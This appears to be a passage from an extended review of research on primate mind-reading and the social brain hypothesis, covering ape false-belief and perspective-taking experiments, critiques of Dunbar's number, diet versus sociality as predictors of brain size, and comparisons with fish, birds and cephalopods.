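The misinformed rivals matter most for the question of deception, because a subordinate that understands false belief should be especially confident against a rival that will head for the wrong barrier. But subordinates treated misinformed rivals no differently from uninformed ones, according to course material from the Open University. They could tell a rival that knew from one that did not, but showed no sign of understanding that a rival can be wrong.

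Hare, Call and Tomasello (2006) tested whether chimpanzees would hide themselves. Eight chimpanzees competed for food with a human in three new situations. They tended to approach the food by a route he could not see, and some took a detour to do so. They did this from their first trials, so they had no chance to learn it during the experiment. This behavior is the best experimental evidence that chimpanzees conceal things on purpose, although concealment requires only an idea of what a rival can see, not of what it believes.

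The first of these findings did not replicate immediately. Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, describes how Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli repeated the food competition with other chimpanzees in 2002 and got negative results. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues suspected that the pieces of food, 1.25 metres apart, had been too close together. They tested this in 2007 by placing the food 2 metres apart, and found the effect again. Chimpanzees have also distinguished opaque from transparent tunnels and open from closed eyes. Halina reports a consensus that they use information about what others can see.

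### Reading behaviour instead of minds

Heyes and Povinelli have both argued that such experiments cannot show that one animal understands what another knows. In the 2001 study, the subordinate could see that the dominant's door was open. Hare and his colleagues supposed that it inferred from this that the dominant knew where the food was and would therefore go there. But the subordinate could make the same prediction without considering what the dominant knew, by using a rule such as "a rival that was facing the food when it went down will go and get it".

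This behaviour-reading objection is hard to answer because an animal can only detect another's mental state from something observable. An animal that understands what a rival knows and one that has only learned to respond to behaviour could use the same cues, so more experiments like the first would not tell them apart.

Call and Tomasello (2008) reply that an animal that understands what another is trying to do should be able to predict its behaviour even in unfamiliar situations, whereas an animal that follows behavioural rules can do so only in situations the same as or very similar to those it has met before. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes a suitable test, in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned towards a second food bucket some metres away. Chimpanzees normally rushed to the bucket ahead of him, but they stayed where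 they were for longer if a call had just come from a walkie-talkie in the same direction. The person made the same movement in both cases, so the chimpanzees were not responding to that movement alone. To explain the result as behaviour reading, one would have to add a rule about people who stand up after a noise.

### A man, two haystacks and King Kong

The usual test of whether someone understands false belief is to ask where a mistaken person will look for something. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes the best-known version, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. Children must then indicate where Sally will think the marble is. They generally pass such tests only after the age of four, but infants have seemed to pass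 simpler tests that measure where the infants look.

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) adapted one of the infant tests for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes sipped juice and watched short films while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the films, a person in a King Kong suit hit a man and then hid in one of two haystacks. In two practice scenes, the man watched Kong hide and then struck the correct haystack with a stick.

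In one version of the test scene, Kong moved from the first haystack to the second while the man watched, then ran away after the man had gone to fetch his stick. The man should therefore expect to find Kong in the second haystack. In the other version, the man left before Kong moved to the second haystack and ran away, so he should expect to find Kong in the first. In both versions, the man came back and walked straight between the haystacks, and the film ended before he struck either. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the last, would correctly anticipate the man's choice in only one version.

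Of 40 apes, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he had last seen Kong. By chance alone, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.098). In a second experiment, Kong stole a stone and hid it under one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes who looked at a box, 17 looked first at the correct one (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes who took part in both experiments, correct first looks were clearly more common than incorrect ones.

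Krupenye and colleagues showed the haystack films to the same apes again, this time giving each ape the version it had not seen. The apes' first looks were correct 19 times and incorrect 12 times, which on its own is consistent with chance (p = 0.28). The apes' success is still worth taking seriously, but it is less secure than the second experiment alone suggests.

Heyes proposed that movements and other features of the films might have drawn the apes' eyes to the correct place without the apes thinking about the man. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues replaced the characters with inanimate objects. The apes made fewer anticipatory looks and showed no bias towards the correct place. This makes Heyes's explanation less likely but does not rule out behaviour-reading. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that the apes could have used the rule that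 people search for things where they last saw them.

Apes had failed earlier false-belief tests in which they had to choose food. But in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues found that apes, as a group, helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false.

Josef Perner and colleagues failed to replicate the infant test with 48 two- and three-year-olds. Other attempts with children and adults have usually reproduced the result when the person sees the object change places, but not when the person misses the move. These failures are a reason to want replications of the ape test from laboratories that did not design it, though they do not show that the apes' result is wrong.

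### Seeing through a screen

In 1998 Heyes suggested a way to tell mind readers from behaviour readers. Researchers would let an animal find out for itself whether it can see through unfamiliar goggles, then test whether it expects someone else wearing them to be able to see. Because the animal has never watched anyone act in these goggles, it has only its own experience to go on.

Karg and colleagues (2015) tried this with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were no more likely to follow the gaze of a person in a see-through mask than that of a person in an opaque one. When competing for food, however, they tried to steal from behind a screen they had found to be opaque rather than an identical-looking one they had found to be see-through.

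Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the idea with the Kong films. They gave 47 apes several minutes with a white cloth barrier. The cloth was opaque for 23 of them, and for the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through up close. The two barriers looked the same from a distance.

All the apes then watched the same film. A man saw Kong put an object under one of two boxes, then went behind the barrier. While he was there, Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached out between the boxes. If apes used their own experience of the barrier to judge what the man could see, those who knew it as opaque should expect him to try the first box. Those who had seen through it should not expect him to choose either box, because he would have watched Kong take the object away.

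The researchers gave each ape a score: the time it spent looking at the first box minus the time it spent looking at the second, divided by the sum of the two. Apes in the opaque group looked longer at the first box (p = 0.019), but those in the see-through group did not, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). First looks, the main measure in 2016, showed no such effect. In the opaque group, seven apes looked first at the first box, six looked first at the second, and ten looked at neither. Kano and colleagues argue that measuring total looking time allows an ape longer to form an expectation, and studies of humans have also found this measure more consistent than first looks. Even so, the evidence comes from 30 apes, and only one of two reasonable measures showed the effect.

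The simple rule that people search where they last saw something does not explain the difference, because all the apes watched the man do the same things. Critics can still modify the rule by suggesting that an ape might learn that one barrier blocks a line of sight and the other doesn't, then apply what it already knows about how others behave when their line of sight is blocked. But such an ape would have a general idea of an unobstructed view and would apply what it learned from its own eyes to someone else's, which is already close to having a concept of seeing. In a 2018 experiment by Robert Lurz and colleagues, chimpanzees gestured to humans who could see them only in a mirror, which also counts against the line-of-sight explanation.

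Not every social animal passes the goggles test. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative result for dogs.

Another possibility is that apes track something simpler than beliefs. The psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill suggest that humans have a quick, inflexible system that records where someone last encountered an object, even if the object has since moved. A system like this would be enough to explain the results from the Kong films. It should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is, such as when they take a rubber snake for a real one. Kano and colleagues agree that apes need to pass such a test before we can credit them with a full understanding of belief.

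### What monkeys seem to know

Monkeys have so far passed tests of understanding what others know, but not what others falsely believe. In experiments with rhesus macaques, monkeys looked longer when a person who had seen a piece of fruit move searched for it in the wrong place, as if this surprised them. When the person had a false belief about where the fruit was, the monkeys looked about equally long wherever she searched, so they seemed to make no prediction about where she would look.

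*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* examines whether rivalry or tolerance makes monkeys better at understanding others. Schwob and colleagues tested 40 Barbary macaques, which are relatively tolerant, and 60 rhesus macaques, which have steep hierarchies and fight more fiercely. Both species live in large groups with ranked families. The rhesus macaques should do better if competition drives social cognition, and the Barbary macaques should do better if cooperation does.

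The two species performed about equally well on each task. Both looked up more often when a person looked up. After a person watched fruit roll into one box, both looked longer when she reached into the other box (4.0 seconds on average) than when she reached into the correct one (2.9 seconds). A third task tested whether monkeys expect a person to keep reaching for the same object after it changes places. This effect was weaker and appeared only when the researchers combined the data from both species and accounted for how interesting the monkeys found the objects.

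Among Barbary macaques, 35% passed all three tasks, compared with 12% of rhesus macaques. But a monkey passed a task if it looked even slightly more in the right condition than in the wrong one. A monkey that looked at random would pass each task up to half the time, and all three up to one time in eight, or 12.5%. The rhesus figure is therefore no better than chance, although the group averages show that rhesus macaques as a group were sensitive to gaze and to where the person should reach.

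The knowledge task also doesn't test whether monkeys track what a person knows, because the person always knew where the fruit was. A monkey that merely expected people to reach for food where it really is would have looked longer at the same outcome. Other experiments suggest that both species distinguish knowledge from ignorance. This study gives no reason to think that fierce competition has made rhesus macaques better mind readers.

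### Bonobos and an ignorant partner

Most tests of apes have a similar limitation. A subordinate in the food competitions could succeed by avoiding food the dominant knew about, without thinking of the dominant as ignorant. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, designed a test in which the ape had to do something about its partner's ignorance.

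Three male bonobos took part: Nyota, Teco, and Kanzi, who was famous for communicating with humans through symbols. Each sat across a table from an experimenter while a second person hid food under one of three cups. A barrier stood between the experimenter and the cups. In some trials the barrier had a window, so he could see where the food went, and in others it did not. After the second person removed the barrier, the experimenter waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If the experimenter found the food, the bonobo got it.

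Each bonobo had 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. The odds that a bonobo would point were about 3.4 times as high when the partner was ignorant (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3), and the bonobos also pointed sooner. When they pointed, they usually chose the correct cup. Nyota pointed less when nobody sat opposite him, so he was not just reaching for the food.

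Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos communicated more to an ignorant partner, and called the study a "valuable contribution". Crockford, Wittig and colleagues had reported something similar in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), which found that chimpanzees were more likely to give alarm calls about a snake when others in the group were unaware of it. The callers' own alarm or their companions' behaviour might have contributed to that result in the wild, but the bonobo experiment controls for both.

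Two replies in 2025 questioned whether the bonobos understood ignorance. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) compare them to a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the glass and point at the key without any idea of what the stranger knew. Likewise, the bonobos might have recognised when their partner knew where the food was, and pointed whenever they had no idea what he would do. To show that bonobos represent ignorance, researchers would need to find that they expect something specific of an ignorant person. For example, bonobos might be surprised if an ignorant person found food on his first guess among 50 hiding places.

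In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) suggests that reward could explain the bonobos' behaviour. They had practised with a partner who always saw where the food went and always found it, so they had learned they did not need to point. The trials with the window were much like the practice, but in the trials without it, a bonobo that kept still got food only when the partner guessed correctly, one time in three. In an earlier experiment with more apes and no practice, Tauzin and colleagues found that apes could adapt their pointing, but only human infants did so to help someone who lacked information.

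Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos' behaviour changed through learning as the test went on, so they are less likely to have learned the difference during the experiment. But they had spent years with humans and might have learned it earlier. We cannot judge how common the ability is from three animals with that history. The study shows that some bonobos adjust what they tell a partner to what the partner has seen. An animal that can do this could also withhold information from a rival, but the bonobos had nothing to gain from doing so in this experiment.

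### What a grasp of belief adds

A primate doesn't need to understand belief to deceive others in most of the ways that field observers have recorded. To lead companions away from food, it only needs to know that they will follow, and to hide from a rival, it needs to know what the rival can see. If it also keeps track of what each rival has seen, it can choose to compete against one that didn't see where food was hidden.

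In all these cases the deceiver keeps a rival ignorant or exploits a reliable response. A deceiver that understands false belief can also predict what a misled rival will do, including where it will search and when it will discover its mistake. It could then plan a deception it has never tried, or tell different companions different things and remember what each believes.

Understanding belief also reduces how much an animal has to learn, as Whiten argued in the 1990s. If an animal can recognise four signs that a rival has seen some food, and needs to predict five things the rival might do, a behaviour reader must learn up to 4 × 5 = 20 connections between signs and actions. An animal that links all four signs to a single state, "knows about the food", and links that state to the five actions needs only 4 + 5 = 9. When it discovers a fifth sign, it learns one new connection instead of five.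 A behaviour reader that groups its rules in this way differs little from a mind reader.

Apes may have an understanding somewhere between the two. Byrne suggests that they grasp how others' actions fit together and what they lead to, without representing beliefs as adult humans do. That would let an ape predict that the man will strike the wrong haystack.

However, foreseeing someone's mistake is easier than causing it. The apes that watched the Kong films saw a mistake they had not caused. Woodruff and Premack's chimpanzees did cause one, but only after long training. A more convincing experiment would give apes an unfamiliar way to mislead a rival and test whether they use it on the first trial, and only when it would fool the rival.

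## Do primates with richer social lives have larger brains?

Tests of living apes and monkeys can show what they understand, but not what made their ancestors cleverer. Researchers study that by comparing the brains of many species, as Dunbar did in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). Such comparisons became the main evidence for the social brain hypothesis.

### Dunbar's number

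Dunbar compared average group size with the neocortex ratio. The unit of comparison was the genus, a set of closely related species. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, list the sample as 38 genera. Those with a higher ratio lived in larger groups, whereas the share of fruit in the diet had no clear link with the ratio. The line that Dunbar fitted was

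log₁₀(N) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(C),

where N is the average group size and C is the neocortex ratio. This is the same as N ≈ 1.24 × C^3.389, so group size rises much faster than the ratio does. A ratio of 2, meaning a neocortex twice the size of the rest of the brain, gives a group of 13, and a ratio of 3 gives a group of 51.

The human neocortex ratio is about 4.1, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.613. Multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, which is the logarithm of a predicted group size of about 148. This estimate became famous as "Dunbar's number", usually rounded up to 150. Dunbar gave the estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 230.

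Dunbar proposed that the size of the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can track, and that a group which outgrows this limit becomes unstable and splits. If a species needed larger groups, for instance as protection against predators, selection would favour a larger neocortex.

Supporters of the figure of 150 point to human groups of about that size, including hunter-gatherer communities, military units, villages in the Domesday Book and networks of people who exchange Christmas cards. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* restated the case in 2025. The Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to keep them below 150 people. But people also live in groups of many other sizes, such as families, towns and nations, so anyone who looks for groups of 150 will find some. Other researchers have reported quite different typical sizes.

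The calculation is also fragile. Humans have a higher neocortex ratio than any other primate, so the calculation extends the line beyond the data it was fitted to. The line is steep there, so a ratio of 3.9 would give a group of 125 people, while a ratio of 4.3 would give 174.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more species and a correction for shared ancestry. They used two statistical methods and several measures of the brain.

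| Method | Predictors | Species | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Neocortex and rest of brain | 71 | 69 | 4 to 292 |
| Bayesian | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 | 5 to 520 |
| Bayesian | Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 80 | 4 to 330 |
| Least squares | Neocortex and rest of brain | 71 | 16 | 2 to 128 |
| Least squares | Neocortex ratio | 71 | 42 | 5 to 336 |
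| Least squares | Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 24 | 3 to 176 |

Lindenfors and colleagues consider the analysis in the first row the best test of Dunbar's idea. An interval from 4 to 292 covers everything from a family to a large village, so the method cannot give a precise number for humans. They also point out that the regression, like Dunbar's, estimates an average, although people usually quote 150 as an upper limit.

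This is a convincing case against Dunbar's number, but not against the social brain hypothesis. Brain size could correlate with group size across primates and still predict group size poorly in a species as unusual as humans. Several studies have replicated the correlation, but most used the same brain measurements, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Fruit or company?

Two studies in 2017 directly challenged the correlation. One began with a contradiction that Alex DeCasien noticed as a doctoral student and described in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*. One earlier paper had found the largest brains in monogamous primates and another in species whose males and females both have several mates, yet both papers presented their results as support for the social brain hypothesis. The hypothesis can fit almost any result if either mating system can count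 as the more demanding one.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) covered 144 species, by Grabowski and colleagues' count, compared with 45 in a well-known 2007 study by Susanne Shultz and Dunbar. DeCasien and her colleagues tested whether diet, group size, social system and mating system predicted brain size, adjusting for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters, and none of the social measures helped to predict brain size.

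Two explanations could account for the link between eating fruit and brain size. Fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a protective skin, so an animal that lives on it may need a better memory and more flexible behaviour. Fruit also provides more usable energy than leaves, so it may simply supply the energy that a large brain needs.

In *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, Powell, Isler and Barton asked how far such results depend on the data. They combined the same brain measurements with two datasets on primate behaviour, one that Isler had compiled and one that other researchers had published earlier. The samples contained about 100 species (99, according to Grabowski and colleagues). In each sample, they tried to predict brain size from body size and five other variables: group size, home range (the area an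 animal uses), diet, whether the species is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

Home range was the most consistent predictor. In the first collection, species with larger ranges had larger brains, and so did species active by day. In the second, only the effect of home range was clear. But when Powell and colleagues restricted both collections to the same species, diet was the significant predictor in the first and home range in the second. The species, brain data and statistical methods were identical, so the results differed because the two collections described the same animals differently.

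Group size was a poor predictor of brain size. Powell and colleagues compared many combinations of predictors and found seven that fitted the full collections of brain data about equally well. All seven included home range, but only two included group size. When they kept only the species whose brains Heinz Stephan and colleagues had measured in 1981, group size appeared in the best model for both collections. Most of the evidence for the social brain hypothesis comes from Stephan's data, so the correlation between group size and brain size seems to depend largely on which primates his team measured.

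None of the five factors explained much of the variation in brain size. Body size alone accounted for 77% of it in the first collection and 73% in the second, and adding all five factors raised these figures to only 80% and 75%. With so little variation left to explain, small errors in the behavioural data can easily change which factor appears to explain the most.

Such errors are hard to avoid because a species has no single group size. Groups in one study population of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across all baboons, estimates of group size vary about twentyfold, and estimates of home range size vary a hundredfold. *Whatever you want* (2019), which describes inconsistent results as "the rule, not the exception" in its subtitle, found that the choice of data and predictors can determine which effects are significant.

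### Does diet select for large brains or only pay for them?

Dunbar replies that these two studies tested hypotheses about constraints when they should have tested hypotheses about selection. People with large houses tend to have high incomes, but their incomes don't explain why they wanted the space. Similarly, a species may need fruit to feed a large brain without having evolved the brain to find fruit. In *Four errors and a fallacy*, Dunbar and Shultz attribute most disputes about large brains to conceptual mistakes like this.

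The reply has a sound statistical basis, as an invented example shows. Suppose larger groups select for larger brains, and larger brains then force a species to eat more fruit. Group size correlates with brain size at 0.5, and brain size with fruit-eating at 0.8. If fruit-eating depends on group size only through the brain, those two will correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A regression that predicts brain size from both will give fruit-eating a standardised weight of

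(0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.71

and group size a weight of

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.21.

Diet looks more than three times as important, even though it did not enlarge the brain. We therefore cannot infer from DeCasien and colleagues' result that finding fruit made primates clever.

However, the weight for group size in this example only falls to 0.21. With 144 unrelated species, that would be about four standard errors from zero, so easy to detect. Shared ancestry makes real samples less informative, but if group size were the main cause, we would still expect some sign of it in the larger samples. Dunbar's reply explains why diet might predict brain size well, but not why group size predicts it so badly.

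Powell and colleagues also answer that if diet matters only because it supplies energy, it should predict brain size better than home range does, and it didn't. This argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, diet and home range are hard to separate, since fruit-eaters have to travel further for food. They accept that constraints and selection are different but doubt that anyone can tell them apart in this kind of data.

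Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, re-examines a 1999 study in which Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn compared pairs of related species to test whether brains take time to catch up when bodies grow. Deaner and Nunn found no lag and no link between group size and brain size relative to body size. With newer estimates of when the species split, Dunbar found a lag. With newer figures for group size, he also found that pairs that differed more in group size differed more in relative brain size (r = 0.61, p = 0.005).

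Dunbar then tested the six possible causal orders of group size, brain size and body size. The only significant one was that group size affects brain size, which affects body size (p = 0.028). He proposes that primates moving into open country met more predators and needed larger groups, that larger groups selected for larger brains, and that richer food and larger bodies helped supply the energy for those brains. The same process went further in human ancestors after about 2.5 million years ago, with meat as the richer food.

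The story is plausible, but the analysis does little to answer the 2017 studies, because it uses only Stephan's brains. Dunbar chose them because the method needs the brain and body weight of the same individual, and because later studies mostly measured the inside of the skull, which overestimates brain size by about 5–10%. Using the same brains as Deaner and Nunn also ensures that any difference in the results comes from the new analysis. But Powell and colleagues objected that this particular set of species favours group size, which reanalysing the same set cannot address.

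The test of causal order is no more decisive. Dunbar found that brain size correlates with both group size and body size, but that group size and body size are unrelated once brain size is taken into account. We would see the same pattern if body size had changed first, then brain size, then group size, or if changes in brain size had led to changes in the other two. Correlations among three measurements taken at one time cannot distinguish these histories. Dunbar and Shultz themselves noted in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) that nearly all research on the subject relies on correlations.

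Grabowski and colleagues modelled brain size as evolving gradually towards a size that suits a species' current diet and mating system, whereas the usual methods assume that it adapts immediately when a species changes its way of life. Under their model, a species that took up leaf-eating recently may still have a brain close in size to its ancestors'. In 128 species, the best model included diet, mating system and group size, which together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

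The largest well-supported effect was for a change in mating system, which was associated with a threefold increase in relative brain size over the 73 million years that the model covers. The change was from females living separately, with a male defending access to several of them, to many males and females living and mating in one group. But the model places this change near the origin of monkeys and apes, whose ancestors also changed in many other ways, so it is nearly a single piece of evidence. A switch to eating leaves roughly halved relative brain size over the same period, although the estimate was only slightly larger than its standard error. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters lost brain tissue because they needed the energy for larger guts.

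Group size had a small negative effect on brain size, which came mainly from lemurs and their relatives. This result supports the idea that social life affected primate brains, but not Dunbar's use of group size to measure social life.

### Which part of the brain, and which kind of social life?

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure brain size differently. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*. They found that sociality tended to correlate with absolute brain size and measures of the neocortex, while diet tended to correlate with brain size relative to what is typical for an animal's body size.

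The choice between absolute and relative brain size matters because a large animal can have a big brain that is small for its body. Researchers who prefer relative size argue that a larger body needs a larger brain just to run it, so only the excess is available for thinking. Those who prefer absolute size reply that an animal thinks with all the tissue it has. Relative size also rises if a species' body shrinks while its brain stays the same. Both 2017 studies adjusted for body size, so they test claims about relative size better than claims about absolute size.

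Measuring the whole brain can also miss opposite changes in different regions. When primates evolve from being active at night to being active by day, the brain regions for vision tend to expand and those for smell tend to shrink. Dunbar (2025), in *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, reports that lineages that took up group living gained mainly neocortex, while those that took up living in pairs gained mainly tissue below it. In meat-eating mammals, *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found no link between sociality and the relative size of the whole brain, but did find one with the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the neocortex.

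The choice of species explains at least part of the conflict between studies. Powell and colleagues used whole brains and still found the link with group size when they included only Stephan's species. Measuring the right brain region will therefore not settle the dispute by itself.

*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (eLife, 2024) looked at smaller regions with better-known functions. The researchers used scans of 31 brains from 16 primate species, including humans. They measured the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and further back. Human and macaque studies have linked the frontal pole with metacognition (judging one's own thoughts), which may also help in understanding others. The dorsolateral region is important for working memory, which holds information in mind while it is in use.

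Of eleven facts about each species' body and way of life, body mass, distance travelled per day and population density best predicted the size of the frontal pole, the dorsolateral region and the whole brain. The researchers treated distance as a measure of how demanding it is to find food, and density as a measure of social demands. Distance had a clear effect on all three sizes. Density had a significant effect on the frontal pole, but its effect on the dorsolateral region fell just short of significance (p = 0.067). The researchers concluded that social life had more influence on the frontal pole than on the dorsolateral region.

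The debate needs evidence like this, which links particular skills to particular brain tissue, but the difference between the regions is too small to support a strong conclusion. The estimated effect of density was 0.011 for the frontal pole and 0.006 for the dorsolateral region, with standard errors of 0.004 and 0.003, so the estimates are compatible with no difference between the regions. The sample was small, and leaving out any one of three species made the effect on the frontal pole non-significant. Density is also an odd measure of social life, because animals may live close together where food is plentiful without interacting much.

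Group size is also an imperfect measure of social complexity, because a large herd whose members ignore each other may be less demanding than a small group with shifting alliances. A 2020 study by Robin Morrison and colleagues found that larger groups of mountain gorillas did not contain a greater diversity of relationships. Lein and colleagues' simulation also showed that group size can mislead when species differ in how often their members interact. Weak results for group size are therefore poor evidence that social life is unimportant, but defenders of the hypothesis can't fairly cite group size only when the results support them.

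*Why big brains?* (2021) shows that the evidence is still mixed. In primates, brain size was linked most consistently with diet, but also with two measures of sociality. In carnivores, brain size seemed to be linked with ecology but not with sociality.

### Fish, woodpeckers and octopuses

Non-primate animals provide further tests because they evolved social lives separately. Very different species are hard to compare, but comparing populations of the same species reduces this problem. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares populations of a wild cichlid in Lake Tanganyika. The fish shelter in empty snail shells and rarely go more than half a metre from them. At one site, shells carpet the lake floor and the fish live in crowds. At another, 14 kilometres away, the shells lie far apart and most fish live in pairs.

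Divers filmed 17 fish at two sites. Those on the dense shell beds had about six neighbours within half a metre, compared with about one at the other site, and interacted with other fish nearly seven times as often. Fish at both sites fed at about the same rate. Ma and colleagues then measured the brains of 43 other fish from the same places. For a fish of average weight, brains were about 17% larger in the crowded population. The telencephalon, a region involved in recognising others and making social decisions, was also larger relative to the rest of the brain.

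The study measured social behaviour directly, which few primate comparisons do. But it covered only one crowded site and one sparse site, so anything else that differs between them, such as the number of predators, could explain the difference in brain size. Fish brains also change a good deal during life, so crowding may have made each fish's brain grow larger without any evolution. That would show that social life uses brain tissue, but not that it selected for larger brains.

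In woodpeckers, by contrast, Natalia Fedorova, Cara Evans and Byrne reported in 2017 that species living in larger, long-lasting groups have smaller brains than the others. They suggest that group life demands intelligence only when members compete, and that birds in a cooperative group can manage with less. That fits Humphrey's view that the difficulty lies in balancing shared and conflicting interests. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs testing on other animals. Solitary African mole-rats also have larger brains than social ones, and so do solitary reptiles, once researchers adjust for body size.

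Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are perhaps the clearest exception. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, but most live alone, die after breeding once and get no care from their parents, and some eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compares 79 species, using predictions from the model behind the cultural brain hypothesis. In one version of the model, animals learn almost everything for themselves, and a large brain evolves if the environment is rich enough to make what they learn sufficiently useful.

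Basava and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and found, as they expected, that species living in shallow water or on the sea floor, where food is richer and the surroundings more complex, had larger brains. Measures of sociality showed no link with brain size. They do not claim to have shown that habitat caused the difference. Still, the existence of clever, solitary animals shows that a large brain does not require an elaborate social life. Social life may still have mattered in primates, whose ancestors faced different problems.

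### An energy budget for the human brain

Correlations don't show what causes what, so in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner instead modelled how a growing female divides her energy at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her acquire more skill, and skill brings in more energy when she overcomes a challenge. But brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and the model uses real measurements of how much. Selection favours the pattern of growth that leaves the most offspring.

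She can face four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, such as finding and preparing food alone;
- cooperative challenges, in which she and a partner work together against nature;
- competition with another individual;
- competition between groups, in which she and a partner face other partners.

González-Forero and Gardner looked for a mixture of challenges that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups. It included no competition between individuals, which is central to Humphrey's ratchet.

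These percentages describe the challenges the simulated females face, not how much brain growth each kind of challenge caused. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skill and put less energy into her own. González-Forero and Gardner therefore conclude that ecological rather than social challenges drove the expansion of the human brain.

This result conflicts with Gavrilets and Vose's simulation, in which rivalry alone was enough to enlarge brains. Gavrilets and Vose chose how much of a disadvantage a large brain would be, so the energy-budget model is a better guide to what a human body could sustain. But its result also depends on how much energy individuals gain from skill. Brains reach human size in the model only if individuals who are already very skilled still gain energy by becoming more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that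 culture made this possible, since people who learn from others always have more to learn. If so, companions still mattered, but more as teachers, as in Humphrey's "polytechnic school", than as rivals.

González-Forero developed the model further in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024). The new version starts with ancestors about the size of australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of early humans, and follows changes in their growth and genes. The simulated lineage reaches the brain and body sizes of seven human and prehuman species. Selection directly favours more egg-producing follicles in adult ovaries, not larger brains, but the genes that increase follicle numbers also enlarge the brain. This link arises only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and apparently a culture that accumulates knowledge.

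On this account, the human brain grew partly as a by-product. This is a problem for both ecological and social explanations, which usually assume that larger brains spread because cleverer individuals did better. But the result comes from one model, which includes only females and so leaves out the contests between males that drove brain growth in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation.

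## Is social skill the same ability as general intelligence?

If the general version of the hypothesis is right, social and technical skill should go together. If the special version is right, an animal can be good at one without being good at the other. Brain measurements cannot settle this, because a large brain may make an animal better at many things or at only a few. Researchers have therefore compared the abilities themselves, first across species and then among individual animals and people.

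### Deception and tool use across species

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of primate research. They counted reports of four behaviours in each species: innovation (finding a new solution to a problem), social learning (acquiring skills or information from others), tool use, and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They took reports of tactical deception from an existing compilation. In total, 62 species had at least one report. Well-studied species have more reports of everything, so the researchers adjusted the counts for the number of articles published on each species.

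Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. The ten correlations ranged from 0.51, between innovation and deception, to 0.74, between extractive foraging and tool use. Reader and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. Each measure's "loading" is its correlation with that combination.

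| Measure | Loading | Loading after correction for shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Extractive foraging | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Social learning | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Innovation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Tactical deception | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of its variation that the common factor accounts for. This share is 77% for tool use and 55% for deception, and averages 65% across the five measures. After the correction for shared ancestry, the average drops to 53% and the share for deception to 30%. Deception therefore tends to increase with technical skill, but much of its variation is independent of the common factor.

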